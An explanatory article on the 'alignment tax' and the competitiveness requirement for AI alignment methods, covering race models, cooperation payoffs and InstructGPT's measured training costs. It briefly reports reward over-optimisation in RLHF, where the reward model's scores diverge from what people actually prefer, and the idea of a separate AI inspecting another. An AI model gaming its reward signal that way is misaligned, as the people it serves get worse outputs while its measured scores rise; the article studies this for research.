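# The competitiveness requirement in AI alignment and the measured cost of training assistants

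## What does it mean for an alignment method to be competitive?

Some researchers apply a competitiveness requirement to AI safety proposals: an AI system that does what people want must be nearly as cheap, fast and capable as the best system anyone could build without caring what people want. Paul Christiano, who later led work on language-model alignment at OpenAI, set out the requirement in a series of essays between 2016 and 2018. The main worry was that developers who skipped an expensive safety method would overtake those who used it. There was little to measure at the time. From 2020 on, companies trained language models to act as assistants and sold them to the public, and the cost of at least one kind of alignment became measurable.

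### Alignment, prosaic AI and assistant training

In April 2018, Christiano defined an AI as aligned with a person when it is trying to do what that person wants. This narrow definition covers motive but not skill. An assistant that buys someone apples, not knowing they prefer oranges, has made a mistake but still counts as aligned. Other researchers use the word more widely, for instance to include finding out what people's values really are. The narrow sense lets researchers ask how much ability alignment takes away. They couldn't ask this if "aligned" already meant "does the right thing and does it well", because an aligned but clumsy system would then be a contradiction.

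Machine learning makes alignment hard because reinforcement learning, in which a program adjusts itself to earn a higher numerical reward, relies on a reward that somebody can compute. In November 2016, Christiano imagined an automated company that used reinforcement learning to maximise profit. It is easy to see how this training would work, because profit is easy to count. The shareholders' wishes have no such measure, and Christiano knew of no ready-made method for training a system to act on them.

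In the same essay, Christiano argued for work on prosaic AI alignment, which means aligning advanced AI built with known machine-learning techniques and no new insight into how intelligence works. He put the chance that someone would build human-level AI this way at more than 10%. If that was possible, he argued, researchers would gain little by waiting, because they could already write down roughly the kind of program they would have to align. Some researchers, especially at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), thought the task was probably infeasible and wanted a much deeper understanding of intelligence first. Christiano replied that no argument for infeasibility was close to rigorous enough to be convincing, and that a proof would be worth having anyway, since people would then know they had to rely on coordination.

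The language models of the 2020s fit the prosaic description well. Each begins as a base model, trained only to predict the next piece of text in a very large collection of writing. A base model may contain a great deal of knowledge and still be awkward to use. Asked for the capital of France, it may answer, or it may write four more quiz questions, since both are plausible continuations of the text.

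Assistant training turns a base model into one that follows instructions and converses. Jan Leike, who led alignment work at OpenAI, lists the usual steps in *Distinguishing three alignment taxes*. Developers collect prompts, and people write good responses to them. The developers then train the base model further on these examples, which is called instruction tuning. The next stage is reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. People compare pairs of the model's own responses and pick the better one, and the developers use those choices to train a second model, the reward model, to predict what people would prefer. Reinforcement learning then pushes the language model towards responses that the reward model scores highly. Finally, people evaluate the trained model.

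The reward model is what supplies the missing number. It gives each response a score, and the usual assumption is that the probability of a person preferring response *a* to response *b* depends only on the gap between their scores:

P(a preferred to b) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_a − r_b))

Equal scores mean even odds, and a gap of 2 means people should choose the higher-scoring response about 88% of the time. Training adjusts the scores until these probabilities fit the comparisons people made. During reinforcement learning, developers usually add a penalty for drifting too far from the starting model, because the reward model is only reliable on text similar to its training data.

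### The standard of 2017

An alignment method is useful only if it avoids unsafe AI without requiring developers to give up much. Avoiding unsafe AI is easy if that sacrifice doesn't matter, because one can always build a spreadsheet instead, as Christiano remarked in February 2017.

Competitiveness was one of three properties that Christiano wanted from an alignment method. He also wanted the method to be secure, meaning that it works even under adversarial conditions, as a cryptographer would demand, and not only in the cases someone happened to try. Finally, it should be scalable, so that it works just as well when the underlying learning algorithms become much more powerful. A reward function that engineers write by hand may be cheap but not scalable, because a sufficiently sophisticated system will find the places where the function departs from what they meant. A method could also be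 scalable but uncompetitive, if it worked at any level of power but always doubled the cost of building a system.

Ideally, a competitive alignment method would produce an aligned system as efficient and capable as the best that anyone could build by any means. For Christiano, this meant that developers should not need extra engineering to align a system in each new domain, or much more data or computation. The method also should not force particular techniques on them or rule out others. Even a safety method that takes no extra resources to run becomes a serious disadvantage if it works only on one type of model and a different type starts to perform better.

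"Not much more" is vague, and Christiano added a more exact test. An alignment strategy succeeds if the extra resources it needs grow sublinearly, so that the share used for alignment research and running overhead falls towards zero as AI systems become more powerful. If *R* is the total resources behind a system and *C(R)* is the part that alignment takes up, the test is whether *C(R)/R* approaches zero as *R* grows.

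Suppose that alignment costs grow as *R* to the power 0.8, and that a project with a budget of $1 million spends $100,000, or 10%, on alignment. If the budget grows 100,000-fold, to $100 billion, alignment costs grow by a factor of 100,000 to the power 0.8, which is 10,000, and reach $1 billion. Alignment's share of the budget has then fallen to 1% and will keep falling as the budget grows, so the method meets the competitiveness requirement. A method that takes 10% of the budget at every scale fails the requirement because its share never falls, even though many companies would willingly pay 10%.

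The test measures whether alignment's share of a project's budget approaches zero as the budget grows, not how large that share is. A method that takes 60% of a small project's budget can pass if its share shrinks toward zero in larger projects, while a method that always takes 2% fails. Passing can also make little practical difference. If alignment costs grew in proportion to *R* / log *R*, where *R* is the total budget, their share would approach zero, but raising the budget from $1 million to $100 billion would only reduce it from 10% to about 5.5%. Predicting whether a real developer will pay therefore requires knowing the size of the share as well as its trend.

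Judging whether a method is competitive also requires a baseline. The best AI that anyone could build by any means is hard to use as one, because it changes over time and is hypothetical until someone builds it. In 2018, Christiano proposed starting instead from what he called an unaligned benchmark, a specific and possibly dangerous design, then asking how it could cause trouble and looking for a safer variant that performs as well. The difference in performance between the two measures how far the safe design falls short.

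### The alignment tax

Most people now call this distance the "alignment tax". The earliest use recorded in Wiktionary's entry for the term is from a talk Christiano gave at EA Global in August 2019, where he credited the idea to Eliezer Yudkowsky, the founder of MIRI. He described the tax as "that cost that I incur if I insist on alignment", a gap between an AI that robustly tries to do what its user wants and one that is simply competent.

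Yudkowsky had argued for the same idea two years earlier, without using the phrase. In *Aligning an AGI adds significant development time*, a February 2017 page on the explanatory website Arbital, he compared two projects to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system with roughly the breadth of human ability. The projects have the same ideas and similar computing power, but one takes every shortcut, while the other hurries only where it can do so and still keep its chance of success above 25%. Yudkowsky proposed that the careful project would normally need at least 50% more time or two more years, whichever is less. It would therefore take at least three years if the reckless project took two, and at least twelve if the reckless project took ten.

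Yudkowsky's case rests largely on analogy. Rockets would be far cheaper to design if explosions did not matter, and NASA, by his account, has written almost bug-free code at a hundred times the cost per line. He also listed precautions he thought a careful project might need, such as a separate AI to inspect the first one, and human approval of major steps, which would limit how fast the system could work. These arguments make some delay very plausible, but they include no measurements from an AI project. They also bear more on the size of the tax for a single project than on how the tax changes from one generation of systems to the next, which is what Christiano's test concerns.

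Christiano's 2019 talk, introduced in his post *AI alignment landscape*, set out two ways of responding to the tax, which are to pay it or to reduce it. Individual developers might care enough to pay it, or governments and companies might reach agreements under which everybody does. Christiano saw two ways to reduce it through technical research. Researchers can take kinds of AI that look easy to align, such as systems with beliefs that people can read and check, and try to make them as capable as their rivals. Or they can look for ways to align the algorithms that already work best, which is the approach prosaic AI alignment takes. A smaller tax would also make agreements to pay it easier to reach and keep.

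LessWrong's entry *alignment tax* points out that the word "tax" is slightly misleading, because aligning a system may take developers' time or extra computation, or reduce performance, as well as require money. The entry describes two extremes: no tax, where alignment doesn't reduce performance and nobody has a reason to deploy an unaligned system, and the maximum tax, where alignment destroys all performance. Sometimes the aligned system performs better than the unaligned one, and the tax becomes an alignment bonus.

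### Lost performance, money and time

A single figure for the tax hides differences that matter to a developer. Leike separates three taxes: performance, development and time to deployment.

A performance tax is a drop in what the model can do compared with its unaligned version. Researchers have usually measured it as a lower score on standard benchmarks. Leike prefers to convert the drop into the extra computation the aligned model needs, while in use, to match the unaligned version. If the model must always write two answers and keep the better one, it uses twice the computation and the tax is 100%. If it must write four answers on a tenth of its tasks and one on the rest, Leike puts the tax at 40%, but the correct figure is 30%, because four times 10% plus one times 90% is 130% of the original computation. The conversion is useful because it expresses lost ability as extra resources,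 which is how Christiano's test is stated. It also shows how demanding that test is, since a model that needs a second answer every time, at every scale, fails it because half of its running computation always goes to alignment.

Development taxes are the effort and expense of the alignment work itself, such as researchers' time, computation, and pay for the people who supply feedback. Leike, who was close to the work, guessed that aligning InstructGPT, OpenAI's assistant version of its base model GPT-3, cost roughly 5–20% of what GPT-3 had cost to develop. He thought most of that cost did not depend on the size of the model. If so, the method would do very well on the falling-share test, because a cost that stays flat while budgets grow tenfold falls to a tenth of its former share. However, Leike added that in practice a larger model justifies a larger team to align it.

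The time-to-deployment tax is the delay between having a base model and having a version aligned well enough to release. The steps of assistant training run one after another, and each needs some debugging. They took about nine months for GPT-3. OpenAI could later produce a fairly good model within three months because it had code and data to reuse. Leike warned against extrapolating from this, because models will eventually do work that people struggle to evaluate, and the existing steps will no longer be enough to align them.

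Evan Hubinger, then at MIRI, had divided competitiveness differently. *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (Hubinger, 2020) called it "a bit of a murky concept" and split it into two parts. A proposal has training competitiveness if a team with a reasonable lead over its rivals could use the training procedure without losing its whole lead. Performance competitiveness depends on whether the finished system would do the jobs that people want advanced AI to do.

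A proposal can be competitive on training cost but not on performance, or the reverse. Imitative amplification, one of the proposals Hubinger examined, trains a model to imitate a person who answers questions with the model's help, then repeats the process with the improved model. Hubinger thought the training might well be affordable for intellectual work, though probably not for fine motor control. Whether the resulting model would be good enough depends on whether people can break every hard problem into easier pieces. If some problems can be solved only by a flash of insight, the method will not solve them. Another proposal relies on reinforcement learning in elaborate environments that reward honesty and cooperation. Such training could cost far more than language modelling, but Hubinger noted that the difference would not matter if nothing powerful can be built without reinforcement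 learning, because language modelling would then not be a real alternative.

Training competitiveness is a looser standard than Christiano's. It lets a developer use part of its lead for safety, so a method with a constant 10% overhead passes easily if the lead is long enough. Whether a method is competitive therefore depends on how far ahead the developer is. Yudkowsky's careful project needs three years where a reckless one needs two. A team using the same careful method could take the extra year and stay ahead if it had an eighteen-month lead, but not if it had a six-month lead.

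This is why time should be listed separately. Daniel Kokotajlo's *Three Kinds of Competitiveness* (March 2020) distinguishes performance and cost competitiveness from date competitiveness, which a system has if developers can create it sooner than its competitors, or not much later. A single measure works less well for time than for performance and cost. One commenter on the post preferred a single measure because people can usually trade performance against cost, which is fair, and Leike's conversion into computation is such a trade. But another commenter observed that some safety schemes are well specified but need huge amounts of computation, while others need little computation but a long period of tweaking and cautious testing. Money can buy more computation much more readily than it can shorten that period.

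The acceptable size of the tax depends on what the system is for. In a market where customers can switch suppliers easily, Leike thought that even a 10% performance tax might be prohibitive. For AI systems that do alignment research, he could imagine accepting a tax of ten or even a hundred times the original cost, since they are not competing for customers. If the computation for that research would cost 1% of the budget for the next AI system, a 1,000% tax would raise it to 11%. Delay would still matter, because if alignment research fell behind, developers would have to slow down or pause the rest of their work on AI, which Leike expected to be very hard to coordinate.

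## Was competitiveness a prediction about developers or a rule for choosing research?

Competitiveness was both a prediction about developers and a rule for choosing research. In February 2017, Christiano gave two reasons for wanting alignment methods to be competitive. One is a rule about which methods deserve researchers' time, and the other is a forecast of what will happen if developers compete and nobody coordinates them. The reasons are separate, so evidence against the forecast doesn't automatically count against the rule.

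### The rule for researchers

The reason for the research rule is that a safety method's overhead is hard to estimate before anyone has built the systems. Suppose a researcher proposes to make AI safe by never using a certain training technique. This isn't competitive in general, because the forbidden technique may turn out to be the best one available, but it is very hard to know how uncompetitive it is. The ban might reduce performance by 2%, or it might rule out every system worth building. Researchers don't have to guess if a method works alongside whatever technique developers prefer and adds little overhead.

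Christiano expected people to be too optimistic about methods whose drawbacks were unknown. He thought the stricter standard would make it easier for researchers to stay honest. He also wanted methods to work across a very wide range of techniques, partly because a method that works in every situation researchers can foresee is more likely to work in those they can't.

This argument does not depend on how companies behave. A world government with no rivals could follow the same rule to avoid finding that safe AI costs more than it expected.

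In exchanges with critics, Christiano said that researchers following the rule would take a line of work that might lead to powerful AI, such as training better neural networks on ever more hardware, and look for a general recipe for turning the resulting systems into aligned ones of about the same ability. He first asked that the recipe require only a fixed amount of extra work, however large the project. He then withdrew this as too strong and asked only that the extra work grow more slowly than the project. If no such recipe existed, he hoped researchers would find a clear reason why, which they could use to persuade others to treat that line of work with care.

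### The forecast about competition

Christiano's other reason was that no developer can safely use an uncompetitive method alone. By default, he argued, the most efficient systems will come from whoever accepts the largest risk of catastrophe, or from people who want unaligned AI. Governments might prevent this by requiring enough investment in alignment or by restricting which systems companies may deploy. But he thought such rules would be hard to enforce within one country and harder between countries, since a country that held back its own AI industry could be overtaken by a less careful one.

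This forecast assumes a lack of coordination, and Christiano softened it further. He expected that society would eventually be able and willing to accept some loss of efficiency for reliable alignment. He argued that a greater loss makes the necessary coordination harder, which is a much weaker claim than that developers will abandon every less efficient method. A modest agreement might be enough to sustain the use of methods that are 10% less efficient, while methods that are ten times less efficient might need a treaty with inspections. In 2016 he had already written that the world could probably cope if everyone agreed to use handicapped AI systems, though with a significant risk of trouble, because a few defectors might rapidly overtake the honest majority.

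The forecast is also about which systems end up ahead, which may not match what each developer does. For example, careful companies could stay careful and fall behind.

Christiano thought there would be some pressure to deploy AI quickly even without competition. In a 2018 interview he called competition, in some sense, the only reason there is a problem, but then estimated that the problem might still be about a third as large without it. He reasoned that most people want nicer things next year, so many would deploy AI as soon as it was practical even if nobody was racing them.

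### How a race can punish caution

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) gives a simple mathematical model of the mechanism behind this kind of forecast. Several teams race to build the first powerful AI. Each has a capability *c* and chooses a safety level *s*, from 0 for no precautions to 1 for total safety. The team with the highest score, *c* − *s*, builds its AI first. That AI works with probability *s* and causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*.

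A team with a capability of 1.0 that chooses a safety level of 0.5 scores 0.5. A rival with a capability of only 0.7 that takes no precautions scores 0.7 and wins, and a disaster is then certain.

In this model, a team gives up one unit of capability for each unit of safety. A more competitive alignment method would reduce that loss. The original model doesn't include this case, but suppose researchers cut the loss to a tenth of a unit, so that the score becomes *c* − 0.1*s*. The more capable team can now choose total safety, score 0.9 and beat the rival's 0.7.

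The teams in the model also choose their safety levels with their rivals in mind. Each team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* measures hostility between teams. At *e* = 0 a team doesn't care who wins, and at *e* = 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. The teams' capabilities are random and spread evenly between 0 and a maximum, µ.

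Suppose first that no team knows how capable anyone is, including itself. All *n* teams then choose the same safety level, and each has a 1/*n* chance of winning. If one team lowers its safety by a tiny amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/µ. Winning instead of losing is worth *s* × *e* to it. Against this, it has added ε to the risk of disaster in the cases where it would have won anyway, which make up 1/*n* of the total. Teams stop cutting precautions when the gain and the loss are equal:

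s × e / µ = 1 / n, which gives s = µ / (e × n)

Safety cannot go above 1, so any larger result means total safety. With two fully hostile teams and µ = 1, each team chooses a safety level of 0.5, and the chance of disaster is 50%. With five teams, the chance of disaster is 80%.

If each unit of safety requires giving up *k* units of capability instead of one, the formula becomes *s* = µ / (*k* × *e* × *n*). Halving *k* helps as much as halving the hostility between teams or the number of teams. Technical work and diplomacy are substitutes in this model, which fits Christiano's view that alignment requires less coordination when it sacrifices less capability. If *k* falls to 0.1, total safety becomes the equilibrium for up to ten fully hostile teams.

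The result is less comforting if the teams know more. The table shows the chance of disaster for two fully hostile teams with µ = 1, calculated from Armstrong and colleagues' formulas, first with their penalty for safety and then with a tenth of it.

| What each team knows | Original price | One tenth of the price |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 50% | 0% |
| Only its own capability | 67% | 1.3% |
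| Everyone's capability | 67% | 9.7% |

Reducing the handicap that safety precautions impose helps in every case, but about a tenth of the races still end in disaster when both teams can see exactly where they stand. Two teams are sometimes so close that even a small handicap decides who wins, and the leader then cuts precautions to stay in front. As with Hubinger's training competitiveness, how small a method's handicap needs to be depends on the developer's lead.

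Armstrong and colleagues thought technology largely fixes how much a team gains from taking risks. They suggested steering research towards approaches with "little return to risk-taking", which is close to what Christiano later recommended. However, they assumed much of what makes the race dangerous. In their model, making a system safer always makes it less capable, there is one race with one winner, and nobody can sell a safer product at a higher price. One other assumption makes the race less dangerous, because a disaster is equally bad for every team and so even a reckless team has some reason to be careful. A real company might lose much less from an accident than the public does.

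### The disagreement about cost

Christiano's strict standard is most attractive if competitive alignment methods exist and researchers can find them. Between 2016 and 2019, people who took the danger equally seriously disagreed about whether researchers could find such methods.

Yudkowsky's 2017 Arbital page was the clearest statement that alignment would add a lot of development time. It estimated at least 50% more time or two more years. He thought alignment could be easy in theory and still add that much time in practice. He argued this partly by comparison with ordinary software projects, where nobody would expect only a 10% longer schedule if a critical feature touched every part of the system and had to work reliably the first time.

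He also argued that a careful team would have to over-engineer nearly everything. The space shuttle Challenger was lost because of its O-rings, the rubber seals in its booster rockets, but the engineers didn't know in advance to strengthen that part and leave the rest alone. A team that doesn't fully understand its AI is in the same position, and has to take many precautions that later turn out to be unnecessary. A team building a later system could avoid some of this extra work, because it can reuse tools and will know more about which parts fail.

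Christiano gave better odds, telling the research group AI Impacts in August 2019 that there was at least a one-in-three chance of solving the problem on paper in advance, with no additional engineering. In AI Impacts' *Conversation with Paul Christiano*, he also said that MIRI disagreed because a large organisation needs many steps to get an AI to work at all and more steps to get it to work safely, all carried out amid the usual chaos. He thought MIRI researchers gave a complete solution on paper a low but nonzero chance.

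The two sides also wanted different things from an aligned system. One interviewer had heard people at MIRI describe their goal as an AI that could work out how to copy a strawberry without causing serious damage. Christiano replied that competitiveness is easy to overlook there, because it is odd to ask whether the AI makes a strawberry as well as anyone else could. He cared more about competitiveness, and he suspected that MIRI was more willing to settle for a narrow system partly because it was more pessimistic about the whole problem.

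In an online discussion of the disagreement, one participant wanted to build the minimum system able to stabilise the world situation, then use the extra time to decide what to do next. Such a system could be worse than its rivals at almost everything, but it would have to exist before a dangerous rival did. The plan therefore demands less of the system's performance but depends heavily on the developer's lead, which is a problem if careful development takes 50% longer.

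The cryptographer Wei Dai was more pessimistic than either side. He accepted that efficient aligned AIs almost certainly exist among all possible designs, but doubted that people would find them in time. An aligned system has to represent complicated human values or keep a human in control, and Dai expected this complexity to make it harder to design, maintain and secure than an AI whose only goal is to make paperclips. Christiano replied that he hoped only that the extra work needed for alignment would grow more slowly than the project.

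Christiano hoped to find either a competitive method or a clear obstacle that would convince people to coordinate. Dai expected the search to produce neither, which was his more damaging objection. He thought aligned systems would take much more time and money, for many messy reasons that no theorem could capture. If researchers proved that one design was hard to align, he thought other people would assume that a different design would work. Christiano answered that agreement about one dangerous line of research would be enough to start with, since its developers could then either change course or accept the need for other precautions.

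Rohin Shah, another alignment researcher, doubted that the strict standards were needed for a good outcome. Christiano aimed for something known to be sufficient and would relax the requirements only after finding a fundamental obstacle. Shah objected that an impossible requirement may be very hard to recognise as impossible. He said researchers might, for example, spend years trying to build a system they could know to be secure, and never succeed or learn why, while the systems people actually trained were robust enough never to fail catastrophically.

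The same could happen with cost. A method that always takes 5% of the budget fails Christiano's test, because its share never falls. Researchers who discarded it could spend years looking for something better, even though every major developer would have paid the 5%. Shah had some reservations about his view, because he could think of a few cases in which conceptual work had been very important. But he and Dai had found the same weakness in the research rule, which is that it works best if researchers can tell when to stop following it.

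### When companies pay for safety anyway

The forecast also depends on how much of the cost a company gets back. In *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019), Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, all then at OpenAI, treated safety as a collective action problem, in which companies would all be better off if all of them were careful, but each has a reason to cut corners. They listed extra testing, slower products and lost revenue as costs of careful development. A company could lose revenue, for example, by refusing to build a facial recognition system that might undermine civil liberties.

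Drug companies also gain a great deal from reaching the market quickly, yet they don't generally race to the bottom on safety. Askell and colleagues thought the most plausible explanation was that regulation, lawsuits and customers make unsafe companies pay for more of the damage they cause. They expected these pressures to be weaker for AI. Customers can't easily judge whether a complex model is safe, many of the possible harms fall on people who never bought it, and the damage from a large accident could exceed what the company can pay.

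They were also unsure that being first matters so much, because a company that enters a market later can learn from the leader's research and mistakes, and some economists think late entrants often do better. Their analysis covers the more pessimistic cases, in which moving first brings at least a moderate advantage.

The core of their argument is a comparison that each company makes. Let *p* be the probability that its rival will be careful. The company gets *a* if both are careful, *b* if it is careful alone, *c* if it cuts corners while its rival is careful, and *d* if both cut corners. It should be careful when

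p × a + (1 − p) × b > p × c + (1 − p) × d

Suppose, for illustration, that *a* is 4, *b* is 0, *c* is 3 and *d* is 2. The company should then be careful only if it puts the chance that its rival will be careful above two thirds. If a cheaper safety method makes being careful alone less damaging and raises *b* to 1.5, that threshold falls to one third. If *b* rises above 2, being careful is the better choice whatever the rival does. A fully competitive method would put companies in this last position, so they could adopt it without an agreement.

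Trust wouldn't be enough if cutting corners against a careful rival had a payoff of 5 instead of 3, because the company would then do better by cutting corners however much it trusted its rival. Someone would have to change the payoffs, perhaps through regulation or legal liability. Askell and colleagues noted that self-regulation seems to have worked better in the American nuclear industry than in the chemical industry, possibly because a government regulator could impose real penalties. They also expected repeated dealings to help, since companies can then build trust and punish those who break it. Armstrong and colleagues modelled a single race, so their model leaves out repeated dealings.

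Companies have good reason to pay for safety when failures annoy their customers or lead to legal action. The forecast that they will neglect safety therefore applies mostly to precautions that are expensive for the developer and mainly protect other people.

### Three statements to test

Three statements capture what the forecast, and the hope behind Christiano's research, imply about the world.

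The claim that, without coordination, developers drop safety measures that put them at a disadvantage is stronger than what Christiano wrote, but it is the version people can check most directly. It would be evidence against this claim if developers spent years keeping measures that made their AI less capable, lost them customers or slowed them down, while rivals went without and no law or agreement required them. The measures would have to leave developers worse off overall, so a filter that irritates some users but wins over large business customers wouldn't count. Testing Christiano's milder forecast also requires checking which companies are ahead. A company that kept such measures and fell behind would fit his forecast, but one that kept them and stayed ahead for several generations of AI would be evidence against it.

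Christiano's programme relies on developers adopting cheap safety measures, since a cheap method does no good if nobody uses it. This assumption would look doubtful if most developers ignored an effective, cheap and well-known measure for years. That could easily happen where the harm falls on outsiders, because even a small cost is then larger than the developer's own benefit.

Adopting an alignment method can also do harm. *Safeguarding the Safeguards* (2023) describes a "dangerous valley", where better alignment makes a system safe enough for its developer to release but still too dangerous for society. Suppose a developer gains 10 if its product works and loses 10 if it fails, while a failure costs everyone else 100. At a 60% risk of failure, the developer expects to lose 2 and doesn't release the product. An alignment method that is easy to adopt but only partly effective then cuts the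 risk to 20%. The developer now expects to gain 6 and releases the product, while everyone else expects to lose 20.

*The cost of alignment stays low as systems grow.* This claim is about technology, so developers' conduct can't settle it. It would be false if the share of resources spent on alignment rose from one generation to the next, if larger models lost more ability when aligned, or if a method that used few resources stopped working on more capable systems and the only replacement used many. A low cost for one model is therefore weak evidence for the claim. Researchers need measurements across several sizes, and evidence that the method still works as well on the larger models. Yudkowsky and Dai gave reasons to doubt the claim, and Christiano, who put the chance of a solution on paper at one in three, also left plenty of room for it to be false.

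The research rule could still make sense even if developers were willing to sacrifice more for safety than the forecast implies. Suppose they had accepted a 20% loss of performance. Researchers in 2017 still couldn't have known whether a particular method's overhead would be 20% or 2,000%, so they would still have had a reason to prefer methods whose overhead was clearly low. That reason would be weaker, though, because overhead that everyone readily accepts is hardly worth years of effort to remove. The rule would face a stronger objection if, as Shah worried, researchers rejected a method with moderate overhead that would have worked, and spent those years on a standard they could neither meet nor prove impossible.

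## How did a 1.3-billion-parameter model come to be preferred to GPT-3?

OpenAI trained the small model to do what people asked, whereas it had trained GPT-3 only to continue text. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu et al., 2022) reported in March 2022 that people preferred the responses of an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters, the numbers that training adjusts, to those of GPT-3, which has 175 billion. The researchers also measured what the training cost and which abilities it damaged. Christiano and Leike co-authored the study, which was an early test of whether an alignment method could be competitive in practice.

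One of the study's prompts defined the word "serendipity" and asked for a sentence using it. GPT-3 wrote three more definitions, each followed by the same request. The prompt looks like a worksheet exercise, and GPT-3 continued the worksheet. The InstructGPT model of the same size wrote about a woman who moves to a new city and stumbles upon a marketing job. GPT-3 could surely have written a sentence like that, but its training had not made it treat the prompt as a request.

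### The earlier work on summaries

OpenAI had already seen a small model beat a larger one on a narrower task. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) used RLHF to train models to summarise Reddit posts, with almost 65,000 human comparisons between pairs of summaries. People preferred the summaries of a 1.3-billion-parameter model trained this way to those written by the posts' own authors 61% of the time. They preferred the summaries of a model ten times larger, trained only to imitate the authors' summaries, 43% of the time.

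Part of this gain came from length, as the models trained on human feedback wrote longer summaries. Adjusting for this lowered their scores by about five percentage points. Some of the gap may also reflect better data rather than a better training method. Stiennon and colleagues spent thousands of hours of labellers' time on the comparisons and couldn't afford to collect a matching amount of high-quality demonstrations for the imitating models.

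They also found that a little optimisation against the reward model improved the summaries. With much more, people liked the summaries less even as the reward model predicted they would like them more, and eventually its scores were negatively correlated with people's judgments. The penalty for drifting from the starting model is meant to prevent this.

In *The N+ Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO* (2024), Huang, Noukhovitch and colleagues later repeated the summary experiment with openly available models of 1 billion to 6.9 billion parameters. They also found that larger models wrote better summaries after RLHF, and their two larger models beat the 1.3-billion-parameter model that OpenAI had released. This is decent evidence that the training method works outside OpenAI, but weaker evidence about what people prefer, because the judge was GPT-3.5, a later OpenAI model.

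### From customers' prompts to a trained model

Ouyang and colleagues applied the same method to almost any task OpenAI's customers wanted a language model to do. They hired about 40 contractors as labellers, after testing how well candidates recognised sensitive content and how often they agreed with the researchers.

The researchers began with instruction tuning on about 13,000 prompts, for which labellers had written good responses. Labellers had also written nearly 90% of the prompts. People using GPT-3 rarely phrased their requests as instructions, so the team had to invent some before it could train the first model that accepted them. Once that model was available, customers started sending their own instructions.

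To train the reward model, the researchers next had labellers rank four to nine responses to each of about 33,000 prompts, most of them from customers. Each ranking contained between six and 36 pairs, so there were about ten times as many comparisons as prompts. They used one 6-billion-parameter reward model for InstructGPT models of every size, because a 175-billion-parameter one was less stable in training and would have made the next stage much more expensive.

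For reinforcement learning, the researchers used about 31,000 customer prompts and no further human labels. The model wrote 256,000 responses, about eight per prompt.

### The training objective

Training tried to make the following quantity as large as possible:

E[ r(x, y) − β × log( π(y|x) / π₀(y|x) ) ] + γ × E[ log π(z) ]

Here *x* is a prompt, *y* is the model's response and E means an average. The first term, *r(x, y)*, is the reward model's score for the response. The researchers shifted the scores so that the labellers' demonstrations scored zero on average.

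The term with β penalizes drift from the starting model. It compares π(y|x), the probability that the model now gives to a response, with π₀(y|x), the probability that the instruction-tuned model gave it before reinforcement learning began. Suppose training has doubled the probability of each token, or word fragment, in a 100-token response. The logarithm of the ratio is then about 69, and with β at 0.02, the penalty is about 1.4. The change is worthwhile only if it raises the reward by more than the penalty. By the formula that links reward scores to preferences, a gap of 1.4 means people would choose the new response over the old one about 80% of the time. Labellers gave poor ratings both to models trained with no penalty and to models trained with one a hundred times stronger.

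The last term, the pretraining mix, gives the model credit for predicting *z*, a passage from GPT-3's original training text. The researchers added eight such passages for every response the model wrote and set γ, the term's weight, to 27.8. They called the result PPO-ptx, after proximal policy optimisation (PPO), the reinforcement learning algorithm they used. In their plain PPO models, γ was zero. The name InstructGPT normally refers to the PPO-ptx models.

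### What labellers preferred

The researchers tested the models on prompts from customers whose data they had not used in training. Their main measure was how often labellers preferred a model's responses to those of a 175-billion-parameter GPT-3 that had received only instruction tuning. The 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT scored higher than the original GPT-3, which had about 135 times as many parameters, both with and without worked examples in GPT-3's prompt.

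At 175 billion parameters, the largest size, labellers preferred InstructGPT to GPT-3 85% of the time, and to GPT-3 with worked examples in its prompt 71% of the time. To write that prompt, two of the authors each spent an hour looking for the text that would best get GPT-3 to follow instructions, and the team kept the version that the reward model scored highest.

If the formula for preferences holds here, a preference rate of 85% corresponds to a reward gap of 1.73, and 71% to a gap of 0.90, so a couple of hours spent on the prompt closed almost half of the gap between the two models. Much of what GPT-3 lacked was an indication of what kind of text to produce, and customers could supply some of that themselves.

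The training also reduced invented facts. On tasks that should use only information in the prompt, such as summarising an article, GPT-3's responses contained made-up information 41% of the time, compared with 21% for InstructGPT. InstructGPT also gave truthful and informative answers about twice as often as GPT-3 on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions. The exception was the 1.3-billion-parameter model, the one preferred to the much larger GPT-3, which was slightly less truthful than a GPT-3 of its own size.

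When a prompt asked for respectful text, InstructGPT produced about 25% fewer toxic responses than GPT-3. Without that request the advantage disappeared, and when a prompt asked for biased and offensive text, InstructGPT was much more toxic than GPT-3. InstructGPT did no better than GPT-3 on two tests of social bias.

### Lost abilities and the pretraining mix

RLHF without the pretraining mix made the models worse at several standard tests. In SQuAD and DROP, a model answers questions about a passage, and DROP often requires counting or comparing numbers. In HellaSwag, it picks the ending that best fits a short description. The researchers also tested translation from French into English. The table shows scores out of 100 with worked examples in the prompt.

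| Test | GPT-3, 175B | RLHF without the mix, 175B | InstructGPT, 175B | InstructGPT, 1.3B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HellaSwag | 79.1 | 75.9 | 82.0 | 55.9 |
| SQuAD | 69.8 | 52.0 | 69.9 | 58.3 |
| DROP | 35.3 | 27.8 | 33.3 | 23.9 |
| French to English | 39.9 | 26.6 | 36.8 | 27.7 |

With the pretraining mix, the largest model beat GPT-3 on HellaSwag and matched it on SQuAD. It was still about two points behind on DROP and three behind on translation.

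The repair was less complete when the prompt gave no worked examples. On SQuAD, the score fell from 64.3 to 43.7 after RLHF and rose to 59.9 with the mix. On DROP, it fell from 27.5 to 13.1 and rose only to 15.2, so the mix recovered about 15% of the loss. This matters because most people don't give an assistant examples before asking a question.

Some scores improved: given worked examples, the largest InstructGPT model scored 76.5% on a test of whether one statement follows from another, compared with 61.4% for GPT-3. Later studies measured lost abilities on many more tasks, but the InstructGPT results had already shown that a single number would not describe the performance tax.

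The researchers also tried a simpler remedy, strengthening the penalty for drifting from the original model. In experiments with the 1.3-billion-parameter model, they raised the penalty's coefficient, β, to 100 times its usual value. The scores on SQuAD and DROP never fully recovered, and the reward fell sharply. Mixing in ordinary text worked better but doubled the time reinforcement learning took.

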